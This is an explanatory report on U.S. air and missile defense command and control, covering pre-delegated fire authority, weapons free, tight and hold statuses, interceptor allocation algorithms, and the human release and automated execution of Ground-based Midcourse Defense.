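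But pre-delegation increases the number of people who can make a mistake, and many of them see less than a headquarters does. A battery that has lost its links may have only its own radar and old orders. The objects it detects may be harmless, since a rocket carrying a satellite looks much like a long-range missile early in its flight. The U.S. Army warns commanders that a space launch could be a disguised attack. That warning makes sense, but it could lead a nervous officer to treat a real space launch as an attack.

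If the United States shoots down another country's test missile or satellite rocket, that country might retaliate. Political leaders may also want to let a missile pass, to avoid a crisis or to keep the enemy from learning how well the defense works. They lose that choice if a unit fires under an earlier instruction before they can stop it. They can narrow or cancel the authority to fire as a crisis develops, but only if they remember what they have delegated and their new orders reach everyone who holds that authority.

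The nuclear comparison is weakest on the consequences of a mistake. A mistaken nuclear air defense shot would have set off a warhead over or near North America. A mistaken shot with an interceptor that destroys its target by collision wastes scarce ammunition, drops debris, and at worst kills the crew of an aircraft. That can be a disaster, but it is not a nuclear detonation, so delegation is easier to justify for today's interceptors than for Eisenhower's weapons.

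Shorter warning times make the argument for delegation stronger now than when the threat was Soviet bombers, which would have taken hours to reach their targets. A short-range ballistic missile takes a few minutes. Yet shorter warning has not always led to looser control. Safeguard faced missiles rather than bombers, and its designers still built it to require a release that only the president could give. Governments therefore have some choice about how much authority to delegate, even when time is short.

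The comparison holds best for what happens to delegated authority over time. Eisenhower's instructions remained an issue for later presidents. Non-nuclear rules of engagement, asset lists and automatic permissions can also outlast the situation they were written for. The danger is greatest when people forget that an old permission is a decision someone could reverse.

Together, the arguments support giving local commanders authority to fire at short-range missiles already descending on a defended place, because time is very short and the flight path leaves little doubt about the danger. The arguments also support tighter control over GMD launches, where there are minutes to decide and the political consequences are larger, and over firing at aircraft, where a mistake is more likely to kill friendly crews. American practice broadly follows this pattern.

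The pattern depends, however, on identifying the target correctly. If software labels a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile, the crew has a false reason to fire. The error may also move the decision from a sector commander, who might have recognized the aircraft, to a battery that already has permission to fire.

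## Weapons free, tight and hold: standing orders to fire or refrain

Commanders use a weapons control status to tell a battery crew that already has authority to fire which objects it may fire at. This standing order applies until someone changes it. The three statuses, free, tight and hold, differ mainly in how sure the crew must be of an object's identity before firing.

### The three statuses

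The U.S. Army (2020) field manual on air and missile defense takes its definitions from joint doctrine, which all the American services share:

- Weapons free is the least restrictive status. Units may fire at "any target not positively identified as friendly".
- Weapons tight is the normal status. Units may fire only at targets identified as hostile under the current rules of engagement.
- Weapons hold is the most restrictive. Units may fire only "in self-defense or when ordered by proper higher authority".

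This wording predates the 2023 edition of that doctrine.

A crew may shoot at an unknown object under weapons free but not under weapons tight. A friendly pilot whose transponder has failed is therefore in much more danger when the batteries below are under weapons free.

The area air defense commander declares the status for a particular area and time, or lets a subordinate commander do so. A status can apply to a type of weapon, a block of airspace or a type of aircraft, so several may be in force over the same city. A commander could, for example, order weapons hold for helicopters and weapons tight for jets.

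The risk that a permissive weapons status poses to friendly aircraft depends partly on the altitude at which a system engages. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), commanders divide the sky into engagement zones and make fighters responsible for some and surface-to-air missiles for others. THAAD and the Navy's SM-3 hit ballistic missiles well above the zones where fighters operate, so they endanger aircraft only along the narrow path of the climbing interceptor. Patriot fires into airspace that friendly pilots also use, which makes a permissive status much riskier for Patriot than for THAAD.

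A weapons control status is also separate from an air defense warning, which is white, yellow or red depending on how likely an attack is. A red warning means an attack is imminent or has begun, but it does not change what a battery may shoot at.

### Orders about a single target

Commanders also use fire control orders to intervene in one engagement without changing the rule for all of them. They can send these orders by voice or data link.

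| Order | What the unit must do | Interceptors already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Attack the named target | Not applicable |
| Cover | Get ready to engage a target, and report when tracking it and ready to fire | Not applicable |
| Hold fire | Stop firing at once | Must not hit the target, if the equipment can prevent it |
| Cease fire, or cease engagement | Stop the firing sequence against one target; tracking may continue | May go on to hit |
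| Engage hold | Keep a system in automatic mode from firing at one target | May go on to hit |

Weapons hold is a lasting restriction that still allows self-defense, whereas the similar-sounding "hold fire" is an emergency order, used mainly to protect friendly or neutral aircraft. In the earlier Patriot example, the interceptor flew for 20 seconds, so an order to stop it would have to reach the crew and take effect within that time.

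Cease fire is usually a routine order, given to keep two units from firing interceptors at the same target. Engage hold, which applies only to Patriot and THAAD, is also used mainly to prevent duplicate shots.

These orders can make exceptions to a battery's status. An "engage" order lets a battery on weapons hold take a particular shot, and a cease-fire order stops a battery on weapons free from taking one.

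### When a battery must ask first

The weapons control status determines which targets a battery may fire at, and the method of control determines whether it needs approval before firing at one of them. Under centralized control, even a battery on weapons free needs approval for each target, while under decentralized control a battery on weapons tight can fire at a hostile target without approval.

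How much crews rely on standing orders depends on the weapon. Patriot crews typically fire at aircraft on specific orders from the commander who holds engagement authority. Crews of the Avenger, a short-range launcher mounted on a truck, more often identify an aircraft by eye and act on the weapons control status in force.

If a battery loses contact with headquarters and operates autonomously, the last status it received still applies. A battery on weapons free could then endanger friendly aircraft, because it still has permission to shoot at unknown aircraft but no longer hears from headquarters which of them are friendly. A battery on weapons tight is safer for friendly pilots, but it may let an attacker through if it cannot identify the target as hostile on its own.

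### Who decides that a target is hostile

Weapons tight depends on someone declaring a target hostile. The power to do so, called identification authority, normally passes down the same chain as engagement authority. According to the U.S. Army, the highest headquarters capable of managing the engagement usually keeps this authority, but short-range units often have to identify targets themselves.

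Identification means deciding whether an object is friendly or hostile. It is separate from classification, which in air defense means working out what kind of object it is, such as a fighter, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile. (The Army uses the same word for sorting warheads from debris in space.)

The best evidence is positive identification, which can come from a coded transponder reply, a visual sighting or the place where the object took off. Without it, crews follow procedure. They presume that an aircraft is friendly if it keeps to the agreed routes and altitudes, and may presume that it is hostile if it doesn't. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also describe extending one aircraft's identity to others flying with it, which they liken to "guilt by association". This saves time, but one wrong label can spread to a whole formation.

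Commanders write hostile criteria for cases without a clear identification. An aircraft may count as hostile if it attacks, appears to be in position to attack, or fails to give the right friendly code. If a commander treats a missing code alone as sufficient, weapons tight becomes almost as permissive as weapons free. How much restraint a status imposes therefore depends on the criteria as well. Such a loose rule is especially risky around civilian traffic, since airliners can keep using international air corridors, even in wartime, until the authorities close them.

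For ballistic missiles, classification comes close to settling the matter. According to the U.S. Army, crews generally consider them hostile.

### A fast track approaches a port

Suppose a Patriot battery is defending a port when its radar picks up a fast object heading for the port, a little over a minute away. The object gives no transponder reply, and nobody has identified it. As is usual, the sector commander decides whether to fire at aircraft, while the battery decides whether to fire at ballistic missiles.

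| Status | If the software classifies the track as an aircraft | If the software classifies it as a ballistic missile |
|---|---|---|
| Free | The track is a permitted target because nobody has identified it as friendly, but the battery needs the sector commander's approval | The battery may fire |
| Tight | The battery may not fire until someone with identification authority declares the track hostile and the sector commander approves | The battery may fire, because the rules of engagement treat the missile as hostile |
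| Hold | The battery must wait for an order unless it has to defend itself | The battery must wait for an order unless it has to defend itself |

An object's label matters most under weapons tight, the normal status. If the software changes the label from aircraft to ballistic missile, a battery that had no permission to fire at the object now has all the permission it needs, even though the object itself hasn't changed.

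Under weapons hold, the problem is whether defending the port counts as self-defense. Because self-defense extends to American forces nearby, a U.S. Navy ship at the pier would probably give the battery a right to fire. Otherwise, according to the U.S. Air Force, the answer is normally in the operation's special instructions. If the port held only an ally's cargo ships, the crew would need to have read those instructions beforehand. The predicted impact point could also decide this, since an error of a few kilometers might move it from the port to the battery.

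### Why missiles get looser rules, and what follows from a wrong label

Ballistic missiles leave less time to decide than aircraft do and are less likely to be friendly, so a commander can set weapons free for missiles while keeping weapons tight for aircraft. Even if both are under weapons tight, the missile rule works much like weapons free, because classifying an object as a ballistic missile also identifies it as hostile.

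These reasons hold for real missiles, but a crew sees only tracks that software has labeled as missiles. The share of those tracks that are actually friendly aircraft can be much higher than the software's error rate suggests, because friendly aircraft usually far outnumber enemy missiles. As a hypothetical example, suppose that in one campaign friendly aircraft make 20,000 flights within view of the batteries, the enemy fires 20 ballistic missiles, and the software recognizes every real missile but mistakes one flight in 10,000 for one. Two of the 22 tracks labeled as missiles, or about 9 percent, would then be friendly aircraft. In 2003, Patriot batteries did shoot down two friendly jets after mistaking them for missiles.

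It is also dangerous for software to label a real missile as an aircraft, because a battery on weapons tight may then spend the last minute waiting for an identification and an approval.

Patriot and Aegis can both assign identities to tracks automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say this speeds up identification in a crowded sky and takes the human out of that step, but they warn that it can also lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, or accidental protection for the enemy. Under their doctrine, units are to resolve doubts about a track before firing if time allows. In a heavy attack, however, a commander may accept weaker identification and more risk to friendly aircraft to keep a nuclear or chemical weapon from getting through.

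The human check on identification is weaker than it looks on an organization chart. The Army lists identification and fire control as separate jobs in the control center, but one person may do both when combat is light or moderate. That person then has no colleague assigned to question the identification. Headquarters may not notice a mistake either, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that units on different data links don't always see the same identification information.

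The crew could look for evidence that does not depend on the label, such as a satellite report of a launch from where the track seems to have started. A ballistic missile track with no detected launch would be suspicious, though satellites could have missed a small missile. But a Patriot crew would seldom have time for this check. Commanders could more realistically decide before the battle which kinds of evidence the crew must have, and have software show at once whether any are missing.

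### "Weapons free" in homeland defense

In the defense of the United States against long-range missiles, "weapons free" instead means the state that the weapons release authority grants for the current threat at the fire control director's request.

In regional air defense, weapons free lets crews shoot at objects they haven't identified. In homeland defense, it comes after someone has determined that a missile threatens the United States, so it doesn't relax the standard of identification. It also covers only the attack in progress, whereas a regional commander can declare weapons free before any target appears, and it then covers whatever enters the area.

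Before that permission arrives, GMD is much like a system under weapons hold, since its crews may not launch without an order from higher authority. The permission resembles an "engage" order, except that it changes the state of the whole system and leaves the choice of interceptors to the fire control software and its crew.

A regional status operates within the theater's rules of engagement, but according to the U.S. Army manual on global missile defense, a weapons free directive from the president, the secretary of defense or another competent authority may modify or override parts of the standing rules.

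The two meanings could cause confusion because the Army's description of the homeland procedure refers to all the weapons in global missile defense, including Patriot and THAAD, and leaves the details to each system. A Patriot crew in a regional air defense could take "weapons free" as permission to shoot at unknown aircraft all night, while a GMD crew in Alaska would take it as permission to launch at the missiles already on its screens.

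## How software allots interceptors to targets

A crew with permission to fire still has to match interceptors to missiles. With a dozen missiles, several launchers and too few interceptors, there are far more combinations than anyone could compare in a minute, so software does the matching, a calculation engineers call weapon-target assignment. People supply many of the numbers it uses, and those numbers can determine which places the defense protects.

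### The formula

In the simplest version of the problem, called static, the defense fires all its interceptors at once and sees no results until the end. The software looks for the assignment with the smallest expected loss:

**Expected loss = Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ, with Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every interceptor i**

The index j numbers the incoming missiles and i the interceptors. Vⱼ is the value the defense loses if missile j gets through. The kill probability pᵢⱼ is the chance that interceptor i destroys missile j. The software chooses xᵢⱼ, which is 1 if interceptor i goes to missile j and 0 if it doesn't. Σ means "add up" and Π means "multiply together". The condition at the end limits each interceptor to at most one missile.

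Since 1 − p is the chance of a miss, the product is the chance that every interceptor sent at a missile misses it. Multiplying by V gives the average loss from that missile.

Suppose the defense has four interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.7, and faces two missiles. One missile threatens an asset valued at 10, and the other threatens an asset valued at 4.

| Interceptors at the missile worth 10 | Interceptors at the missile worth 4 | Expected loss |
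|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4.08 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.11 |
| 0 | 4 | 10.03 |

The even split is best, even though one missile threatens two and a half times as much as the other, because each additional interceptor sent at the same missile adds less protection than the one before.

The best split depends on how much each place is worth. If the less valuable place is worth 2 instead of 4, the even split loses 1.08 on average and the 3–1 split loses only 0.87. The 3–1 split becomes better when one place is worth more than 1/(1 − p) times the other, which is 3.33 times here. Above 37 times, the best plan leaves the less valuable place undefended.

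The split also depends on the kill probability. If it were 0.5, the switch would come at a ratio of 2, and the original values of 10 and 4 would produce a 3–1 split. An engineer who revised the estimate could therefore change the plan even if the commander ranked the places the same way.

### What to minimize

*Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) also considers another sensible goal, maximizing the chance of hitting every missile. With values of 10 and 2, the 3–1 split that minimizes average loss has a 68 percent chance of hitting both missiles, while the even split has an 83 percent chance.

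Norkin also sets a ceiling on each missile's chance of getting through. In the example, a ceiling of 10 percent requires two interceptors per missile. A ceiling of 5 percent requires three per missile, or six for both missiles, so a defense with only four interceptors would have to raise the ceiling or exceed it.

For nuclear attacks, the chance of stopping every warhead is probably a better measure than average loss. Wilkening (2000), in *A simple model for calculating ballistic missile defense effectiveness*, defines the defense's objective as a specified probability that no warhead gets through. According to the American Physical Society, a defense against nuclear ICBMs offers decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect, because even one successful missile would be a catastrophe. Average loss makes more sense for conventional missiles aimed at an airfield, which can often keep operating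 after a few hits.

Planners must also choose whether to assign values to the missiles or to the assets they threaten. These two approaches can lead to opposite plans when several missiles are aimed at each asset. In *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, Hosein and Athans imagine 100 missiles attacking ten equally valuable assets, with ten missiles aimed at each. The defense has 200 interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.6, and any missile that gets through destroys its asset.

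If the defense sends two interceptors at every missile, about 16 missiles get through. But an asset survives only if none of the ten missiles aimed at it gets through. The chance of that is 17 percent, so fewer than two assets survive on average. The best single salvo sends four interceptors at each missile aimed at five of the assets and none at the missiles aimed at the others. About 51 missiles then get through, but 3.9 assets survive on average.

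Preferential defense means deliberately leaving some assets undefended. Hosein and Athans (1990) point out in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I* that it works only if the defense knows where each missile will land. Otherwise, the software has to assign values to the missiles and try to stop the most dangerous ones.

### Finding the best assignment

With 20 different interceptors and 10 missiles, there are 10²⁰ ways to give every interceptor a target. In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that deciding whether any assignment keeps the expected loss within a given limit is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed assignment quickly, but nobody knows a method that is sure to find one that meets the limit quickly in every case.

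A case with two targets shows why allotting interceptors is difficult. The targets are equally valuable, and the interceptors vary in quality, but each is equally effective against either target. The best plan divides the interceptors into two groups, with the chance that all the interceptors in a group miss as nearly equal as possible between the two. Finding that division is like picking numbers from a list so that they multiply to a given product. The blog post *Weapon-target assignment problem* (2013) offers a proof of NP-completeness based on this puzzle, known as subset product.

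The difficulty largely disappears if the interceptors are identical. A "greedy" method then finds the best answer by assigning interceptors one at a time, each to the target where it reduces the expected loss most. In the example with values of 10 and 4, the first interceptor goes to the more valuable target and saves 7. The second goes to the less valuable target and saves 2.8, the third goes to the more valuable one and saves 2.1, and the fourth goes to the less valuable one and saves 0.84, which gives the even split. Hosein and Athans prove that this method is optimal when each extra interceptor adds no more than the last.

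The greedy method can fail badly when the interceptors differ. Glazebrook and Washburn (2004), in *Shoot-Look-Shoot*, give a case with two shots and two equally valuable targets. Shot A is certain to destroy target 1 and has a 90 percent chance against target 2. Shot B has a 90 percent chance against target 1 and none against target 2. The greedy method uses A on target 1 and destroys only that target, because B cannot destroy target 2. Firing B at target 1 first, then A at target 2 if B hit or at target 1 if B missed, destroys 1.81 targets on average. The same problem can arise in a network such as IBCS that chooses among launchers in different places.

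Exact methods guarantee the best assignment of interceptors to targets without checking every possibility, because they can rule out large groups of assignments at once. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar et al., 2007) reported that these methods could handle up to 80 weapons and 80 targets. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) describes a method that scales to 10,000 of each on a laptop and exactly solves, in seconds, some problems that used to take hours. The method starts with a limited list of possible interceptor groups for each target and adds only groups that could improve the plan.

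Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, still call exact methods impractical for large real-world problems. Bertsimas and Paskov's result makes that hard to accept for the static problem. A missile defense battle usually involves dozens or hundreds of objects, so getting the values and kill probabilities right is now harder than computing the allocation for a single salvo.

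Mammadov and colleagues address a different problem, that the weapons may be on separate platforms with poor communications. Uncoordinated fire can waste many interceptors. *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* (Hong, 2026) compares spreading 21 interceptors evenly over ten identical threats with assigning them at random, where each interceptor has a kill probability of 0.8. About 4 percent of the threats get through when the interceptors are spread evenly, and about 17 percent when they are assigned at random.

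In a method proposed by Mammadov and colleagues, each platform calculates how much its own weapon would reduce the total loss and sends that number to its neighbors as a bid. The network resolves conflicts between bids for the same target and accepts bids for different targets at the same time. In simulations, this produced better plans with less communication than two earlier methods. But no single computer holds all the information, so an extra step would be needed to collect it before a commander could approve the whole plan.

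Learning-based methods replace part of the calculation with a model trained on experience or text. In an early example, Callero designed a program to allocate defensive missiles using a decision rule that improved as it played through simulated attacks. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), a large language model assigns ten interceptors to ten targets that threaten three assets. It receives a written goal along with distances, closing speeds, threat levels and the time until each target arrives.

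A commander might like to state priorities in ordinary words, but "protect high-priority assets" does not specify how much more one asset matters than another. The language model has to infer those relative values. Unless someone also writes down the values, nobody can calculate how far the model's plan is from the best one. The model was tested in a two-dimensional simulation small enough for an exact method to solve, so the reason to use it here is convenience rather than better plans.

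### Firing in stages

In the dynamic version of the problem, the defense can see some results before it fires again. In the simplest case, it has two interceptors to use against one missile. It can launch both without waiting, which is called a salvo, or it can fire one, check the result and fire the other only if the first missed, which is called shoot-look-shoot.

At 0.7 per shot, both methods have the same chance of success:

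**1 − 0.3² = 0.91**

The salvo always uses two interceptors per missile. Shoot-look-shoot uses one, plus another in the 30 percent of cases where the first misses, for an average of 1.3. Against ten missiles, shoot-look-shoot uses an average of 13 interceptors, compared with 20 for the salvo. A stock of 16 would be enough about 99 percent of the time.

This saving assumes that the sensors always tell hits from misses. Suppose they mistake one miss in ten for a hit and one hit in five for a miss. The defense then sometimes stops too early, which lowers the chance of success to 0.89. It also sometimes fires at debris, so the average number of interceptors used rises to 1.41.

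Shoot-look-shoot also requires enough time to assess the first shot and fly a second interceptor, which the earlier GMD example did not allow. Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), a post about GMD, suggests that a more likely sequence is one shot, a look, and then several shots together. At the last chance to fire, there is no reason to save interceptors for another try at the same missile.

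A second stage can save many more assets when there is time for one. In the attack on ten assets, Hosein and Athans have the defense fire one interceptor at each of the 100 missiles, see which survive, and then assign the other 100 interceptors. At least 7.1 assets survive on average, compared with 3.9 after the best single salvo, and the first stage leaves no asset undefended.

Software can plan the stages by working backward from the last one:

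**F(n, s, t) = max over x of E[X + F(n − 1, s − x, t − X)]**

The software calculates how many interceptors to fire now, given the number of salvos left, interceptors left and missiles still flying. It tries every possible number and picks the one that destroys the most missiles on average over all remaining salvos. It uses an average because the number of missiles each salvo destroys depends on chance. This version of the calculation, from Glazebrook and Washburn, assumes that all interceptors are identical, that all missiles are identical, and that the defense always knows which missiles it has destroyed.

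F is zero when no salvos are left, however many interceptors remain. The calculation thus gives no value to interceptors left over after the battle, and it assigns all the remaining ones in the last salvo. If a commander expects another attack tomorrow, someone has to add that attack to the problem.

### When interceptors fail together

All these formulas multiply the interceptors' chances of missing, which is correct only if the interceptors fail independently. But interceptors of the same design can share a defect. In 2013 a GMD interceptor failed in a test, reportedly because of a battery problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* notes that the problem was apparently common to every interceptor carrying either of the two kill vehicle models then in use. Earlier tests had not revealed it because their conditions were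 less demanding.

Bad data can also make every shot miss. If the software mistakes a decoy for the warhead, even four interceptors will all go to the decoy.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a shared fault that makes every interceptor miss, and that otherwise each has a 78 percent chance of a hit. A single shot still succeeds about 70 percent of the time, so tests of single interceptors might match the simple formula. Results would differ from the formula when the defense fires more than one interceptor at a target.

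| Interceptors fired at one missile | Chance of a hit if failures are independent | Chance of a hit with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 86% |
| 4 | 99% | 90% |

Firing more interceptors cannot raise the figures in the last column above 90 percent. An officer who reads "99 percent" on a screen may believe that the missile has a one in 100 chance of getting through when the chance is one in ten.

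Waiting to see the first result is more useful here than the simple comparison suggests, because after a miss the crew might try a different type of interceptor or aim at a different object. When there is no time to wait, mixing interceptor types in one salvo offers some of the same protection, but not if they all rely on the same bad track.

### The commander's intent as settings

The settings that express a commander's intent, as the U.S. Army describes them, correspond roughly to parts of the assignment problem.

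| Setting | What it tells the software | Closest part of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Defended area | Which areas to protect | Which missiles have a value above zero |
| Defense strategy and execution plan | How to allocate interceptors and which assets to defend | The values, and the number of shots per target |
| Mission constraints | Further limits on allocation and on how to carry out an engagement | Which assignments the software may consider |
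| Reserve | How many interceptors to hold back | The number of interceptors available |

Each setting implies a judgment about risk, even if nobody states it. In the four-interceptor example, holding one back raises the expected loss from 1.26 to 2.10. If the only reason to hold it is that another missile might follow, threatening something worth 10, the spare interceptor would reduce the loss from that missile by 7 on average. The reserve then makes sense only if the chance of a follow-up is above 12 percent. An intelligence officer may be able to estimate that chance, but the assignment software cannot derive it from the tracks.

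A fixed firing doctrine of two shots per target is easy to understand and rehearse, but it can waste interceptors on unimportant targets. A more flexible approach assigns each interceptor a value and counts firing it as a loss of that value. If the value is 1 in the example, the first three shots are worth taking, but the fourth is not because it saves only 0.84.

The same reasoning can justify letting a missile through. That is easy to accept when the missile will land in the sea or an empty field, but much harder when it is heading for a small base and the last interceptors are guarding a city. Software can make either choice by the same comparison of numbers, so the commander has to decide beforehand whether letting the missile hit the base is acceptable.

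### Does choosing the settings amount to control?

The allocation software's settings apply to every shot, and with the same tracks and kill probabilities, different settings can lead it to protect different places. The planner who decided that a port mattered more than a barracks has more influence on the result than an operator who approves 12 recommended launches in a minute.

But people control an outcome only if they can roughly foresee it, and small changes in the settings can have large effects. When one place in the example is worth 10, the software assigns two of the four interceptors to a second place worth 3.1, but only one to a second place worth 2.9. Few commanders could explain why they had chosen 3.1 rather than 2.9, or the reverse.

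The ten-asset case is more troubling. A commander who rates all ten assets equally has made a clear decision, but the best single salvo leaves five of them undefended, and the ratings don't determine which five. The choice could depend on the order in which a programmer listed the assets, so it would be strange to say that the commander chose to give up those five.

The settings also can't correct a mislabeled track or a kill probability based on easy tests. By choosing the settings, commanders control the defense's policy, provided they have seen in simulations what the settings do in many different attacks. They have not judged whether a particular object in an actual attack is a missile worth shooting at.

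### When to overrule the computed plan

The U.S. Army lets crews change the allocation during a battle only if the changes are authorized and necessary to carry out the commander's intent. The Army says the crew's judgment is still needed because the software can plan only against threats for which it can compute a firing solution, which excludes enemy missiles still on their launchers.

An operator has good reason to overrule the software's plan when they have information that the software lacks. For example, the operator may know that the enemy has more launchers ready, that the defended base has been empty since morning, or that two interceptors have just failed in the same way.

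The look of a plan is a poor reason to override it. In the ten-asset attack, the best single salvo leaves half the assets undefended, and an operator might want to divide the interceptors more fairly. Doing so would cut the expected number of surviving assets from 3.9 to 1.7. A commander who considers it unacceptable to leave assets undefended in this way should forbid it before the attack.

Software could help by showing how much a change to the allocation would raise the expected loss. In the four-interceptor example, moving one interceptor to the more valuable target raises it by only 0.21, so even a modest reason might justify the move. Moving one the other way raises it by 1.85 and needs a much better reason. These figures are only as reliable as the kill probabilities behind them, but they would let an operator distinguish a precaution that adds little expected loss from a serious gamble.

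In a large raid, a crew has no time to weigh each assignment like this. Changing one setting, such as the reserve, is quicker than reassigning interceptors one at a time, but it also changes the plan for every incoming missile, including those the crew has not yet looked at.

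## Ground-based Midcourse Defense: human release, automated execution

Ten soldiers, five in Colorado and five in Alaska, are always on watch over the software that would assign GMD's interceptors to incoming missiles. They need permission from the weapons release authority to launch. Once they have it, they start the engagement and the software carries out most of the remaining steps.

### Two crews, either of which can fight alone

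The Colorado crew comes from the Army's 100th Missile Defense Brigade and works at Schriever Space Force Base, in a control room called the missile defense element. The Alaska crew comes from the brigade's 49th Missile Defense Battalion and works in the fire direction center at Fort Greely.

The commanders of the two units described the crews' jobs in a 2022 Breaking Defense interview, *Here’s how the soldiers assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles*. Each crew has a director and a deputy, who judge the situation, make decisions and talk to the weapons release authority. Sensor operators study the incoming data and suggest courses of action, but don't operate any sensors. The rest of the crew run the secure communications, monitor the system's health and carry out the steps needed to launch.

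The Fort Greely crew engages the missiles already in the air. The Colorado crew directs those engagements through Fort Greely, considers what may come next and advises the head of Northern Command. It would therefore fall mainly to the Colorado crew to consider how many interceptors to save for a second salvo, and mainly to the Fort Greely crew to work out how to handle a particular warhead.

If one control room goes down, the other takes over its work. The Army calls this failover, and the crews train for it. According to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a fire control upgrade called 7A was meant to replace aging launch equipment and make it easier to switch between redundant systems. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops the system, had delivered a version of 7A by 2019, the latest fire control delivery that CSIS lists.

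Failover protects the defense against the loss of a control room, but not against the loss of contact with the weapons release authority, because neither crew can assume that authority. A Patriot battery that loses contact with its headquarters falls back on its last orders and its right of self-defense. The U.S. Army describes no equivalent for GMD. If GMD crews need permission every time, an enemy could prevent them from firing by cutting one communications link. If a standing order allows them to fire when contact is lost, they hold pre-delegated authority that the public doesn't know about.

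U.S. Northern Command took over the crews' two units from Strategic Command on October 1, 2023. The Army's manual on global missile defense, published two months earlier, lists them under the old arrangement. The change probably had little effect on launch decisions because Northern Command already controlled the crews during operations. But the official who permits a launch and the soldiers who carry it out now belong to the same command. General Gregory Guillot led that command as of March 2026, according to the *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot* (2026).

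The Army's Space and Missile Defense Command remains Northern Command's Army component for GMD, so Cutshaw and Parcus (2026), in *As space, missile defense tech evolves, warrant officers remain Army’s ‘honest brokers’*, still count the brigade's warrant officers as part of the Army command. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request for Missile Defense and Missile Defeat Programs*, Gainey (2026) told Congress in April that the joint staff that plans missile defense worldwide was moving as well, to become part of Northern Command's new Joint Task Force Gold.

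### From the first report to the engagement sequence

In the U.S. Army's account, a GMD launch passes back and forth between software and people.

| Step | Who or what acts | What the step settles |
|---|---|---|
| Report the launch and track the missile | Satellites and radars | That something is in flight, and its path |
| Predict the impact point and propose a solution | Fire control software | Which interceptors could hit it, and when they must leave |
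| Check the engagement criteria | Crew | Whether the missile meets conditions that commanders set earlier |
| Request release | Director | That the crew considers the case ready for a decision |
| Grant "weapons free" | Weapons release authority | That the system may fire at the current threat |
| Pass on the permission | Northern Command's missile defense officer | That the Colorado director may act |
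| Start an engagement sequence for each threat | Fort Greely crew, on the Colorado director's instruction | Which missiles the software is to attack |
| Carry out the engagement | Fire control software | When each interceptor leaves |

The orders pass through several people. The earlier example left 450 seconds for a human decision. If the request, the reply, the message to Colorado and the message to Fort Greely took 20 seconds each, they would take 80 seconds in total, leaving about six minutes to think.

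Those minutes are more useful if the people have something to check the software against. Officers decide whether a launch is an attack partly from a separate missile warning network, which has its own data and voice links. But that network and GMD's fire control both use the early warning radars and infrared satellites. A false track from one of these sensors could therefore reach the official twice, once as a warning and once as a firing solution, and look like confirmation. Agreement between a satellite and a radar is better evidence, because the two detect different things.

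### What the permission covers

The U.S. Army says that trained personnel control the release of interceptors. This seems to conflict with its description of "automated execution" as soon as interceptors become available to the fire control software.

People can release the interceptors and software can still launch them if release means making the interceptors available to the software. People then decide whether the software may launch and at which missiles, and the software launches each interceptor at the time its plan requires. By Work's test, this makes GMD semi-autonomous, because people choose the threats before the software starts.

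On this reading, one approval can cover many launches. Suppose ten missiles are incoming and the firing doctrine calls for four interceptors at each. One official grants one release, the Fort Greely crew starts ten engagement sequences, and the software launches 40 interceptors. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) estimates that the United States has only 44 of these interceptors. It has had that number since November 2017. Their replacement was due in 2028, but CSIS reports that the Missile Defense Agency rescheduled the program because of problems with the rocket motor and now aims for a flight test in 2029.

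The Army's wording could also mean that the crew makes interceptors available in batches. If the crew made only two per missile available to the software, the crew would still decide whether to fire the other two. The Army doesn't explain who makes interceptors available or in what quantity, and refers readers to a separate manual for details of GMD operations.

It is also unclear where "the current threat" ends. If an eleventh missile appears five minutes after the release, the crew might be able to treat it as part of the same attack and start a sequence against it at once, or the director might have to ask for permission again. The first rule is quicker, but it makes the release more like a standing order, because it covers missiles that nobody had seen when the official gave permission.

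On the public evidence, the official at Northern Command approves a firing state, and the crew narrows that approval to particular missiles when starting each sequence. The Army's description includes no requirement that a person approve each interceptor separately.

### "Human-in-control"

The U.S. Army calls this arrangement "human-in-control". The term mainly means that the crew can change the battle while it is under way, to keep the system within the commander's intent and a firing doctrine that others approved beforehand. It therefore describes supervising a plan. Although it sounds like "human in the loop", it doesn't imply that anyone has judged each shot.

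If the Colorado crew heard just after the release that the enemy was preparing three more launchers, it could recommend a larger reserve of interceptors, and the software would then drop some of the later shots it had planned. But the crew couldn't make up a new policy itself. Breaking Defense quotes the brigade's commander as saying that crews act on Northern Command's current firing doctrine.

These changes can affect only interceptors still in their silos. The Army's description of GMD includes no method for recalling an interceptor after launch. If an official learned halfway through a ten-minute flight that the target was a rocket carrying a satellite, it might be too late to stop the intercept.

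Terms like "in the loop" therefore fit only part of the engagement. People are in the loop until the crew starts the sequence, and then on the loop, with less ability to intervene after every launch.

A further upgrade could give commanders slightly more time to decide whether to fire. According to CSIS, the next fire control version, 7B, was to support interceptors that can fly with either two or three of their rocket stages. An interceptor that skips its third stage can release the kill vehicle sooner and hit a warhead closer to U.S. territory. This would let commanders fire later and still intercept the warhead, although they might prefer to use the extra time for a second shot.

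### What the release authority needs to know

Because one release covers so much, the information behind it matters a great deal. According to Hensley and colleagues, after an intercontinental missile is launched, the release authority must identify the launch, determine whether it threatens the United States, and decide to engage early enough for the interceptor to hit the warhead in midcourse. They put the missile's entire flight at less than 30 minutes.

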